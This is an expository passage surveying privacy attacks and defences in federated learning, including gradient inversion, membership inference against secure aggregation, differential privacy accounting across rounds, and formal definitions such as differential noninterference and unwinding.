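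According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), recent attacks that use discrete search or analyse the rank of attention matrices (in effect, the number of independent vectors that went into them) recover text more accurately, sometimes almost perfectly. Rounding or noise can disrupt methods that filter candidates in this way. *TIGER* (2026) replaces strict filtering with a search for vectors close to the permitted combinations, on the view that the failures of earlier attacks on larger batches and imprecise gradients may understate the risk. *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains over earlier text attacks on long sequences and larger batches, where those attacks had degraded most.

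Du and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to large deployments. Most text attacks they reviewed target classification, whereas language models mainly train to generate text, and training GPT-3 involved batches of up to 3.2 million tokens. They also note that clients often send only part of the gradient, which gives an attacker less information. Even so, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reconstructs images when clients train only small add-on matrices in a vision transformer, a method called low-rank adaptation. The attack uses single-step updates on batches of 4 and 16, and an image generator pretrained on data similar to the client's.

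### Servers that change the model

A server that tampers with the model can recover more. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe an earlier attack in which the server altered the first layer's weights so that few records activated each neuron, and recovered about half of a batch of 100. Their own version mainly sets the biases to control how many records activate each neuron. With a sample of similar data to calibrate the biases, it recovers more than 90% of the records in batches of several hundred on many datasets. Without such a sample, it still recovers 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images.

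*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can also get around secure aggregation, however many clients take part and even if the cryptography is perfect. The server sends different models to different clients. If it can make every update except one equal to zero, the sum is the remaining client's update, just as when a server invents clients that send 0. This attack would fail if clients could verify that they had all received the same model.

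Clients can also check for tampering. In *Hear No Evil* (2025), each client runs a statistical check on the model's weights before training, and the paper concludes that, with suitable detection, malicious servers pose no serious threat to practical systems. That conclusion applies only to altered models, and only when clients run the check. The passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi uses ordinary random weights, so there is no tampering to detect.

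### Finding one record in a sum

A membership test needs much less information than a reconstruction. *DeSIA* (2025), for example, describes one that works from published statistics.

Whether such tests make secure aggregation look safe can depend on which messages they examine. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested individual clients' messages. Without masks, 61% to 70% of the records that the attacker identified as training data were in fact training data. With masks, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. This confirms that the masks hide individual messages, but the server also receives their sum.

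Ngo, Östman and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. A simple calculation shows how a sum of updates can reveal which update one client sent. Suppose 1,000 clients take part, and the server knows that a particular client sent one of two possible updates, which differ by 0.001 in every entry. Suppose each entry of the other clients' updates varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the sum, the other 999 clients produce a standard deviation of about 0.32 per entry, more than 300 times the difference between the two possible updates. One entry therefore reveals almost nothing, but a test that combines a million entries separates the two possibilities by 3.2 standard deviations, and the server guesses correctly about 94% of the time.

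The calculation assumes that the server knows how the other clients' updates vary, which is rarely exactly true. Those updates can hide a client, but unlike the noise in differential privacy, they are not calibrated to do so, and they hide less when they are predictable.

A server can also combine information from many rounds. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), a passive server extracts only the features its detector needs from each round's summed update, then works out each client's share of them. This gave more accurate membership tests than first trying to recover complete updates. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), a malicious pharmaceutical company can test whether some partner trained on a particular sample, but it can't tell which one if all partners take part in every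 round.

The attacks differ greatly in what they assume:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Division and subtraction | One client's single-step gradient | A fully connected first layer |
| Search for matching data | One client's update | Usually the labels, and few local steps |
| Search with an image generator | One client's update | Images similar to the client's |
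| Different models for different clients | The sum | Control over which model each client receives |
| Property or membership tests over many rounds | Many sums | Data to train a detector, and records of who took part |
| Membership test on one sum | The sum | Candidate updates, and statistics about the other clients |

Du and colleagues rank such assumptions by how easily a real server could meet them. The easiest is access to the update and the model, followed by general facts, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Knowing the client's data distribution or training settings is a stronger assumption, and they consider tampering unrealistic because clients could notice it.

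### Defences without a proof

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, either by rounding each entry to a few bits or by sending only the largest entries (sparsification). Several researchers have suggested that this also protects privacy. In separate tests, Yue and colleagues rounded entries to three bits, dropped 95% of them, and sent only each entry's sign. Their attack still recovered recognisable images in every case. They also defeated Soteria, which alters the data's representation in one layer, and PRECODE, which inserts a random step between two layers, although both defences had worked against older attacks.

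Du and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about rounding. They simulated 100 clients that trained two image models and included the attack by Yue and colleagues in their tests. Rounding to two bits defended one of these models with an accuracy loss of at most 5%. Clipping hardly helped, even at a setting that damaged the model. The two groups used different networks, image sizes and training set-ups, so both results may be right. If so, the protection from rounding depends on these details and is not guaranteed when one of them changes.

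Another defense sends a substitute for the real gradient. *CAFE* (2021) does this for vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different information about the same people. The client generates random gradients, sorts their entries by size, and looks for one within a set distance of its true gradient, sorted the same way. The substitute must stay close enough to be useful for training, so it may also preserve information useful to an attacker, and stopping one reconstruction method does not limit what another could extract. *Gradient-based defense methods for data leakage in vertical federated learning* (Chang and Zhu, 2024) addresses the same setting.

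A fixed distortion offers even less protection, because an attacker who knows the method may be able to reverse it, as the server did with the step size in the one-weight example. *Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) rescales each client's steps based on that client's earlier steps, which could disrupt a simple attack. But the paper makes no privacy claim for the method, since an attacker who knew the algorithm and the client's training path could in principle recover the original gradient.

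### Attacks on differentially private training

Noise with a known distribution allows a proof that can be compared with experiments. Yue and colleagues tested FedCDP, in which clients clip each record's gradient to length C and add Gaussian noise, at stated values of ε from 1.0 to 108. The reconstructions became worse as the noise increased, but some structure remained visible even with the most noise, when the model had lost much of its accuracy.

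This seems to contradict the theory, probably because of how the experiment measured noise. If a client's image is equally likely to be any of a million candidates, an attacker at ε = 1 can pick the right one with a probability of at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. At the experiment's strongest setting, the noise had 100 times the power of the gradient. In a layer with a million weights, that is a standard deviation of at most C/100 per weight, or C/25 after adding up the noise from a batch of 16 records. The Gaussian example in the previous section needed a standard deviation 100 times larger than that, four times the sensitivity, to reach ε = 1 with a small δ.

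The stated values can therefore hardly describe what the server learns from a single update. The paper also pairs the strongest noise with the largest ε, although more noise should give a smaller ε. Visible leakage would be expected in theory at noise this weak, so these images don't refute the theory.

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) describes an attack that exploits a related imbalance. In local differential privacy, each client adds its own noise before sending anything. The noise has the same scale for every weight, but the information about a small batch can be concentrated in a few neurons of a specially built layer. Clipping limits the total length of the gradient, so the fewer neurons are active, the more each one stands out above the noise. The attack reconstructed images well from small batches and worse from larger ones. If an attack succeeds despite correctly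 added noise, ε is too large to prevent reconstruction, but the differential privacy guarantee still holds.

The theory also predicts that reconstruction should fail at values of ε that permit accurate membership tests. At ε = 10, the limit allows almost perfect membership tests. But if a nine-digit number could be any of a billion possibilities, the same ε limits the chance of guessing it to about 0.002%, again ignoring δ. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* reports that Carlini and colleagues extracted social security numbers from trained language models and that differentially private training stopped the attack, which fits this prediction. The limit is weaker against an attacker who already knows most of the digits, because fewer possibilities remain.

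If a membership test succeeds more often than the limit on the attacker's advantage allows, the implementation may be faulty or, as in the tests by Humphries and colleagues, the training records may be related.

### What a failed attack shows

Noninterference and differential privacy are claims about every possible attacker, so attack experiments can disprove them but cannot prove them. A successful attack can also set a lower limit on ε. When δ is negligible, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of the attack's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate. A valid test that identifies 60% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members shows that ε is at least ln 60, or about 4.1. A test with equal rates gives a lower limit of 0, which is compatible with any ε.

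Some gradient inversion attacks fail because of faults in the attack itself. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports such a case in tests on the object detector YOLOv8-nano with stored normalisation averages. The mismatch that guides the attack's search varied by only about one part in ten billion. The attack returned a uniform image at ordinary computer precision and faint but visible structure at double precision.

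To separate weak attacks from uninformative gradients, the same study moved step by step from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random ones of the same size. When YOLOv8-nano normalised with the client's own data, the best random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the true image in 97% of comparisons. A search that follows the mismatch downhill therefore has little to guide it. This is better evidence than a failed reconstruction, but it applies only to that kind of search, not to attacks that divide gradients or test membership. The check also stopped working for large images, where even the resistant models passed.

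Failed attacks still help estimate risk. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the country's privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, though not easily, and the providers didn't extend the project. Evidence that attacks usually fail could reasonably affect such a decision. But the reassuring results above concern images, and the Swedish project used tables of patient data. On one table of smartphone sensor readings, the passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered every record in a batch of 64 and almost half of a batch of 128.

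## Stating differential privacy for a protocol of many rounds

A guarantee against every attacker has to cover attackers who adapt to what they see. The definition of differential privacy given so far compares the outputs of a procedure that runs once. A federated server reads the updates from each round before deciding which model to send next, so a definition for the whole protocol has to compare the attacker's views.

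Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, define the property for a party that holds data and answers an attacker's questions, where each question may depend on earlier answers. The same idea works for a protocol with many clients. Let A be an attacker's strategy, which fixes the parties the attacker controls and what they send after every possible sequence of messages. Let View_A(x) be everything those parties see when the clients hold the data x. The protocol satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

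Pr[View_A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[View_A(x′) ∈ S] + δ

for

- every allowed strategy A,
- every client that A does not control,
- every pair x and x′ that differ only in one protected unit of that client's data, and
- every set S of views.

The sets contain whole views, so the definition covers an attacker who compares messages from different rounds.

An example shows why the strategy matters. Suppose a client holds a number x between 0 and 1 and the loss is ½(wx − 1)², so the gradient is x(wx − 1). At w = 0 the gradient is −x. Replacing the client's number changes the gradient by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1 gives ε = 1. But a malicious server could send w = 1,000. The gradient is then 0 if x = 0 and 999 if x = 1, and the same noise does almost nothing to hide which of the two values the client holds.

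This client might still satisfy the definition in *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011), which assumes honest-but-curious parties. Up to t parties may pool their inputs, random choices and messages, but all parties follow the protocol, and a server that does so might never send such a large weight.

Vadhan and Wang point out that a protocol protects against malicious coalitions of all parties but one exactly when each party's rule for answering messages, taken separately, satisfies the definition against everyone else. A designer can therefore check a client's software alone and treat the rest of the system as the attacker.

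### Whose view

Suppose 1,000 clients each hold a number between 0 and 1, and a designer wants ε = 1 for each number. In central differential privacy, a trusted server collects the exact numbers and adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to their sum. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the error in the mean is typically 0.0014. The guarantee protects clients from people who see the result, but not from the server.

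In local differential privacy, each client adds noise of scale 1 to its value before sending it, so the guarantee also protects clients from the server. The sum of the 1,000 noise values has a standard deviation of 45, which raises the error in the mean to 0.045. Better noise can't close this gap. Beimel and colleagues proved that if each client sends a single message, the error in the sum is at least proportional to √n/ε for n clients, and that a few extra rounds don't remove the problem.

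Distributed differential privacy is nearly as accurate as the central version and doesn't require clients to trust the server. As *DisAgg* (2026) describes it, each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum, which contains as much noise as a trusted server would have added. For Gaussian noise, a standard deviation of 4 on the sum gives ε = 1 with δ = 0.000003. With 1,000 clients, each client's share has a standard deviation of 4/√1,000, or about 0.13.

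| Version | Who adds the noise | What the server receives | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, once | 1,000 exact numbers | 0.0014 (Laplace) |
| Local | Every client, in full | 1,000 noisy numbers | 0.045 (Laplace) |
| Distributed | Every client, a small share | The noisy sum | 0.004 (Gaussian) |

A trusted server that added the same Gaussian noise would also have an error of 0.004, so the distributed version loses no accuracy here.

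The noise shares protect clients only when added together. Anyone who reads a single message with noise of 0.13 can tell a 0 from a 1 more than 99.99% of the time. The privacy guarantee for the sum also depends on every client adding its share, and *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) warns that malicious clients may add none. If half the clients leave theirs out, the noise on the sum falls from 4 to 2.8, and ε rises from 1 to about 1.5. The same happens if half the clients collude and subtract their own noise from the sum. A designer can compensate for losing half the shares by making every share √2 times as large.

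Secure aggregation works with whole numbers that wrap around, so the noise must be whole numbers too. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, draw it from a discrete version of the Gaussian distribution. The sum of discrete Gaussian values, unlike that of ordinary Gaussian values, doesn't follow exactly the same kind of distribution, but they proved that the difference is tiny. For two values with a variance of 3 each, it changes the probability of any total by less than one part in 10¹². In an earlier scheme, all clients generated the same noise from a shared secret seed, so a single curious client could remove it. With independent noise from each client and 16 bits per number, the new method nearly matched the accuracy of a trusted server.

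*Belt and Braces*, a review of the field, describes another distributed method, in which a trusted shuffler mixes the clients' noisy messages so that the server can't tell which client sent each one.

The same run can also have a different ε for each view, so a reported ε means little unless the observer is specified. Suppose each of the 1,000 clients adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4 to its own number. Against the server, which sees each message, ε is 1. Against a stranger who sees only the sum, the noise has a standard deviation of 126, and ε is about 0.024 at the same δ. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) notes more generally that local and central accounting can give values of different orders of magnitude for identical algorithms.

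### When the guarantee depends on cryptography

The distributed guarantee assumes that the server learns only the sum. Secure aggregation ensures this only against attackers with limited computing power, because clients expand their masks from short seeds. An attacker who could recover the seeds would see each client's number with noise of 0.13, so ε would be about 66 instead of 1.

The definition at the start of this section considers every set of views and every attacker, however powerful, so this protocol does not satisfy it at ε = 1. Beimel and colleagues give a computational version. Let D be any efficient algorithm that reads the view of a coalition T and outputs 0 or 1. For every such D, every polynomial p and all sufficiently large k, the protocol must satisfy

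Pr[D(View_T(x)) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[D(View_T(x′)) = 1] + 1/p(nk),

where n is the number of parties and k is a security parameter, such as the length of the keys. The last term replaces δ. It must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial, so longer keys make it negligible.

This weaker definition allows better protocols. Beimel and colleagues describe one that adds encrypted numbers, protects against coalitions of half the parties and has an error of about (log n)/ε. It needs a constant number of rounds and a number of messages proportional to n. They proved that without computational assumptions, a protocol with few rounds and at most nt/4 messages has an error of the order of √n, where t is the size of the coalition it must resist. For 1,000 parties and coalitions of 500, nt/4 is 125,000.

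### One record or one client

Systems also differ in the unit they protect. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide to private synthetic data, calls this unit "paramount" for understanding a guarantee.

Suppose each of the 1,000 clients holds 100 numbers between 0 and 1 and sends their mean, and a trusted server adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the sum of the means. Replacing all of one client's data changes the sum by at most 1, so ε is 1 for a client. Replacing one number changes it by at most 0.01, so ε is 0.01 for a record. Two papers could report these different values of ε for the same run, and the smaller value would not mean that the system was more private.

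The appropriate unit depends on the clients. If the clients are phones, protecting a whole client roughly protects a person. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Federated f-Differential Privacy*, give the example of hospitals that jointly train a model for COVID-19. Whether a hospital takes part isn't sensitive, but each patient's record is, and hiding the hospital's entire dataset would take far more noise. But a patient with ten records at one hospital, or one at each of three, gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests, because of group privacy.

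The unit is a separate choice from who adds the noise, so the label "local" can be misleading. Local differential privacy requires any two possible inputs from a client to look similar. A hospital can instead add noise while it trains, so that the federated server can't detect any single patient's record but can still learn a lot about the hospital's patients in general. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, criticise earlier reviews for calling such systems "local" merely because the central server is untrusted.

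The protected unit can be smaller than a record. Label differential privacy protects only each record's label, such as a diagnosis, and treats the rest of the record as public. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* objects that this leaves demographic and health-related features outside the privacy budget.

### Clipping

Clipping to a length C keeps the sensitivity finite whatever model the server sends, even w = 1,000. To protect individual records, a client clips each record's gradient at every training step. To protect a whole client, the client can train normally and clip the total change it would make to the model.

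*Belt and Braces* describes differentially private federated averaging with a trusted server. In each round the server samples some clients, limits the length of each client's model update, averages the updates and adds Gaussian noise.

Choosing C involves a trade-off. In the example with three clients and a starting weight of 0, the changes are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Clipping with C = 0.5 reduces the last change to 0.5, so the new model, without noise, is 0.4 instead of 0.5. A second round corrects this, because no change from 0.4 exceeds 0.5, but it also adds privacy loss.

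More rounds don't always bring the model closer to the best one. Suppose three clients hold 0, 0 and 0.9, so the best model is 0.3. With C = 0.1, training settles at 0.05, because there the two clients holding 0 each pull the model down by 0.05 and the third can push it up by only 0.1. Halving C halves the noise, but it can bias the model against clients whose data are unusual.

### Adding up the rounds

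In training, each round's query depends on the outputs of earlier rounds. Basic composition, which adds up the values of ε, still holds in this case. It is too pessimistic for long runs because its bound allows for every round's output favouring the same dataset as strongly as that round's ε permits.

Suppose a client answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times, each time telling the truth with probability 0.525, which gives ε = 0.1 per answer. Each answer shifts the logarithm of the probability ratio up or down by 0.1. The total would be 10 if every shift had the same sign, but most of them cancel, so it averages only 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. It reaches 5 with a probability of about three in a million, so the 100 answers together satisfy ε = 5 with δ = 0.000003.

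The advanced composition theorem generalises this. In its usual form, k releases with parameter ε each satisfy a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

with an additional δ′ that the designer chooses. When ε is small, the total grows roughly with √k instead of k.

The calculation is even simpler for Gaussian noise. Suppose an attacker knows everything except whether one client's number is 0 or 1. In each round, the attacker can obtain that number plus noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging T rounds reduces the noise to σ/√T, and no attacker can do better, so the T rounds reveal exactly as much as one round with noise σ/√T. They reveal no more than this even if each query depends on earlier answers.

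To keep ε = 1 and δ = 0.000003 over 3,000 rounds, σ must therefore rise from 4 to 4√3,000, or about 219. Basic composition would require a σ of about 11,700. With 1,000 clients in each round, noise of 219 on the sum shifts the mean by about 0.22, which is large for values between 0 and 1.

Privacy accountants often use Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the average of the probability ratio raised to a power α, rather than the ratio's maximum. For Gaussian noise, the Rényi bound is α/(2σ²) per round, and the bounds add up over rounds. A designer can convert the total to an ordinary ε by adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) and choosing the α that gives the smallest ε. For the 3,000 rounds above, this gives ε = 1.29, while the exact value is 1.

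The number of rounds also affects accuracy. In tests with logistic regression, *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) found that the error first fell with more iterations, because the model fitted the data better, and then rose because noise accumulated. At the strictest privacy setting tested, the error climbed sharply after about 100 iterations.

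A phone may also take part in several training runs at once, and an attacker could use answers from one run to choose questions in another. Vadhan and Wang proved that this adds no privacy loss when every run satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, but their bound for (ε, δ)-differential privacy was weaker. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) cites later work that extends the optimal composition bound to interleaved questions, so designers can analyse each run separately.

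### Random participation

Designers can reduce the noise if each round uses only a random sample of clients. Suppose each client takes part with probability q, and let P be the probability of some outcome when a particular client is absent. If that client's data are available, it stays out with probability 1 − q, and the outcome has probability P. Otherwise the probability is at most e^ε × P. Overall, it is at most

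(1 − q + q e^ε) × P.

For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the factor is 1.017, so ε for the round falls from 1 to 0.017. Over 3,000 rounds, basic composition gives a total ε of 51 instead of 3,000, and advanced composition gives about 5.8 with an additional δ of one in a million.

This reduction, called privacy amplification by sampling, depends on the attacker not knowing who took part. If the attacker knows that the client was in a given round, the bound for that round is the full factor e^ε. The reduction therefore holds against outsiders and other clients, but not against a server that picks the clients or can see which ones respond.

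The sampling must also actually be random. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, explain why this is difficult with phones. Phones are available at different times and in changing numbers, so a phone that is available only when few others are has a much higher than average chance of selection. Dropouts distort the sample further. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, also notes that developers can't simply distribute DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, because the server doesn't control how clients sample their own data.

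### Noise that cancels between rounds

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues developed an algorithm that does not need random sampling, called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader). Each model depends on the running total of all updates. If the server adds independent noise in each round, the noise in that total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. DP-FTRL instead adds noise that is correlated across rounds, so it partly cancels in the total.

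The server groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to the sum of each block. To get the total after seven rounds, it adds the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the total contains three noise values instead of seven.

Each update now counts in several blocks, which offsets part of the saving. Over 3,000 rounds there are 12 block sizes, from 1 to 2,048, so a client that takes part once affects up to 12 blocks. The combined change has a Euclidean length of up to √12 × C, so each block needs √12 times as much noise as a single round would. Any running total combines at most 11 blocks, so its noise is at most √(12 × 11), or about 11.5, times that of a single round. Independent noise in each round would instead give a final total with √3,000, or about 55, times the noise of a single round.

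The guarantee doesn't depend on random participation and holds for any order of clients, even one an attacker chooses. It does depend on how often each client takes part. The privacy analysis in the first published version of the paper was wrong for training that passes over the data several times, because it didn't account for one person contributing to several single-round blocks and more than once to a larger block. In the corrected analysis, DP-FTRL starts to outperform DP-SGD with sampling at a larger ε than before for long training runs, and at the same ε as before for short ones.

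With eight rounds, a client that takes part once changes four blocks by C each, for a combined length of 2C. If it takes part in rounds 1 and 2, it changes two single-round blocks by C and three larger blocks by 2C, for a length of √14 C ≈ 3.7C. If it takes part in rounds 1 and 8, only the largest block contains both updates, and the length is √10 C ≈ 3.2C. Designers can therefore limit the noise by capping the number of times a client takes part and requiring a long gap between contributions. A phone can enforce the gap by recording when it last contributed.

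Such limits matter in practice. The Gboard training run for Japanese had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, drawn from 8.5 million phones, so a phone took part 2.3 times on average.

### Bounds that stop growing

With a constant step size and constant noise, the privacy loss under these rules keeps growing as training continues. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents bounds that level off. In its version of federated averaging, clients clip their gradients, train for several steps and add Gaussian noise to the model they upload. The protected unit is one record.

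Privacy loss here means the largest shift that replacing one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the step size in round t is proportional to 1/t, the paper bounds the loss after T rounds by √(2 − 1/T) times the loss of the first round. The total therefore stays below √2 (about 1.41) times the first-round loss, however long training lasts.

The theorem compares only the final models of two runs, so it doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the earlier models. In the three-client example with a step size of 1, each new model is the mean of the clients' numbers plus fresh noise and doesn't depend on the previous model. An observer who sees only the final model therefore learns as much as from one round. An observer who sees all 3,000 models can average them, which makes the privacy loss √3,000, or about 55, times as large. Sun and colleagues say they want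 to protect the combined model when the server sends it back to the clients, but a client that joins several rounds sees several such models.

The restriction is unnecessary when the steps shrink, because a record's influence on round t falls in proportion to 1/t while the noise stays the same. Ordinary Gaussian composition then gives a total loss of √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) times the first round's loss. This factor is at most about 1.28, which is lower than 1.41, and it covers an observer who sees every combined model. The shrinking influence of later rounds also limits what the model can still learn.

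The paper also gives a bound that levels off for a constant step size, but it appears to be wrong as stated. Suppose the loss is linear in the weights, so the gradient doesn't depend on them. Replacing a record then shifts the model by the same amount in every round. After T rounds, the total shift is T times that amount, while the noise has grown only by a factor of √T. The privacy loss therefore grows with √T without limit, even for an observer who sees only the final model. Linear losses satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition, and making them very slightly non-convex would barely change the result. *It's Our Loss* (2024) cites a theorem on linear losses that implies the same growth when every record takes part in every step.

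*Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025), which studies federated learning over wireless channels, states the conditions for its levelling-off bound. The model must stay within a bounded region, so that two runs can't keep drifting apart as they do with a linear loss, and the attacker must see only the final model. The paper notes that such bounds generally don't exist if the server sees every round.

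Hiding the intermediate models may not help much. *It's Our Loss* constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) found that hiding them gave no extra protection when batches were large relative to the noise. With small batches, the privacy loss levelled off, whereas for convex losses it falls towards zero. In federated learning, these results apply to the stranger who receives only the finished model. The server sees every round, so bounding what it can learn requires composition over all of them.

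### Other clients and the server

Zheng and colleagues introduced federated f-differential privacy, which makes the observer part of the definition. For each false-positive rate, a function f gives the lowest false-negative rate that any attacker can achieve when guessing which of two datasets was used. A common choice is Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ, which requires the guess to be at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. At μ = 1, an attacker's advantage is at most 0.38.

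Zheng and colleagues define two guarantees for a client's records. The weak version limits what any single other client can learn from the models it receives. The strong version limits what all the other clients can learn by pooling the models they receive. Neither definition covers the server's view, although in their system the server never receives exact updates because each client adds noise during local training.

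Random participation protects a client from other clients more than from the server. If each client joins a round with probability p, one client can learn about another from that round only if both take part, which happens with probability p². The attacker's advantage from a single round is therefore at most p², or 0.0625 for p = 0.25, provided nobody reveals the list of participants. The server knows the list and receives the client's noisy model directly, so only the noise limits what it learns.

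For the strong version, the paper multiplies the bound on μ by √(m − 1), where m is the number of clients. In one experiment, 100 clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with all of them taking part in every round. The model reached 90% accuracy after 93 rounds at μ = 2.71, compared with 98.7% without noise. The strong bound would be 2.71 × √99, or about 27, which offers practically no protection.

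Post-processing gives a much better bound. The server computes everything it sends to the other clients from the noisy models it has received, so even a coalition of all the other clients can learn no more about a client's records than the server can. The figure of 2.71 already limits the loss from all of that client's noisy training steps, so it holds against both the server and the coalition, without the factor of √99. If a trusted server added the noise instead, a finite μ would still hold against the other clients, but not against the server, which would see the exact updates.

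## Formal definitions that join the two properties

The definition based on views covers a whole federated run, but it gives no method for checking a particular program. For noninterference, unwinding provides one by replacing a condition on whole histories with conditions on single steps. A similar method for differential privacy predates federated learning.

### Differential noninterference

*Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (Tschantz, Kaynar and Datta, 2011) addresses database systems such as PINQ, which resembles an ordinary SQL database but returns noisy answers. A proof that the noise is correct covers only the function that computes an answer. The surrounding program also stores records, discards some of them and answers queries while new data arrive, and any of these steps could leak information.

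The model represents the whole system as a probabilistic automaton. Its inputs are data points, each holding everything collected about one person, and queries from an untrusted "data examiner". Its outputs are responses, which the examiner sees, and hidden internal steps. Each action leads to a probability distribution over next states. In any state, the automaton either accepts every input or produces exactly one output. If it could produce several, something outside the model would have to choose between them, and that choice could depend on the data.

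Let i be a sequence of inputs and trace(i) the random sequence of queries and responses that the examiner sees. The automaton satisfies what the paper calls ε-differential noninterference if

Pr[trace(i) begins with a sequence in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[trace(i′) begins with a sequence in S]

for every set S of finite sequences and for all i and i′ such that inserting one data point somewhere in one of them gives the other. The definition uses beginnings of traces because the system may run forever, while the examiner only ever sees a finite part.

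The name comes from the definition's likeness to Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, which requires that deleting all of a group's commands change nothing visible. Here, deleting one data point may change the probabilities by up to a factor of e^ε, and deleting n data points by up to e^(nε). At ε = 0, the examiner's trace has the same distribution as if nobody had entered any data, which is probabilistic noninterference.

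The definition fixes the queries in advance, but a real examiner chooses each one after reading the last answer. For pure ε, the same bound holds in both cases. The inequality holds separately for each possible sequence of queries and answers, and the examiner's strategy only determines which sequences can occur, so adding the inequalities over those sequences gives the same bound. This argument fails with a δ, because each sequence could add its own δ to the total.

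### How a full array leaks

The paper's example program keeps t arrays of data points, each with a maximum length, and puts new data points into the current array. It answers each query from all the arrays, then moves on to the next array and empties it. Each data point therefore contributes to at most t answers. If every answer satisfies ε-differential privacy, basic composition suggests that the whole system satisfies tε-differential privacy. Tschantz and colleagues found that it guarantees only the weaker 2tε-differential privacy.

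The noise works as designed, but the array's maximum length causes extra privacy loss. Suppose an array has room for two data points, and 0.2 and 0.5 arrive. If someone enters 0.8 before them, the array keeps 0.8 and 0.2, and the program drops 0.5. The two versions of the array then differ by two data points, one added and one removed, so group privacy gives 2ε for each answer.

If the arrays can never fill up, the total is tε. If the arrays instead shared one limit, so that the program dropped data only when the whole memory was full, no finite ε would hold. A data point in one array could then push out a later one meant for another array, which could in turn affect what the program drops after that, so one person's data could influence every future answer.

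A federated server that stops collecting after a fixed number of updates has a similar problem. A phone that reports early can displace another phone, so its presence adds one update to the sum and removes another. A privacy analysis that counts only the added update would underestimate the sensitivity by up to a factor of two.

### Unwinding with a budget

Rushby's version of unwinding uses one relation between states, "looks the same to u". Differential privacy needs more than one. If two states counted as similar whenever the probabilities of their next answers were within a factor of e^ε, each answer could add another factor of e^ε, and the probabilities of a sequence of 100 answers could differ by a factor of e^(100ε).

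Tschantz and colleagues therefore use a family of relations, one for each amount of leakage. If two states are related at level b, the rest of the run may add at most b to the privacy loss. In the example program, suppose there are three arrays that never fill up, and compare a run in which 0.8 has just arrived with a run without it:

1. At this point, the two states are related at level 3ε.
2. The program answers a query. Any particular answer is at most e^ε times as likely in one run as in the other. After the same answer in both runs, the states must be related at level 2ε.
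3. A second answer brings the level down to ε and a third to 0. The program then empties the array that held 0.8.
4. The two states are now identical. Level 0 requires everything that follows to have the same probabilities in both runs, and it does.

Multiplying the factors gives e^(3ε) for the whole run. At level 0, the condition is the ordinary unwinding condition for probabilistic noninterference, so the family extends unwinding.

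A person has to invent the family, but the paper gives an algorithm that checks a proposed family in polynomial time. The algorithm accepts only if the system satisfies the property. A rejection is inconclusive, because a badly chosen family can be rejected even when the system satisfies the property.

The proof can also treat the noise separately. A designer first checks that the function computing an answer is differentially private, then represents it in the larger model as a single step that draws from the right distribution. To check the function, Tschantz and colleagues model its program as a Markov chain that stops when it reaches a result.

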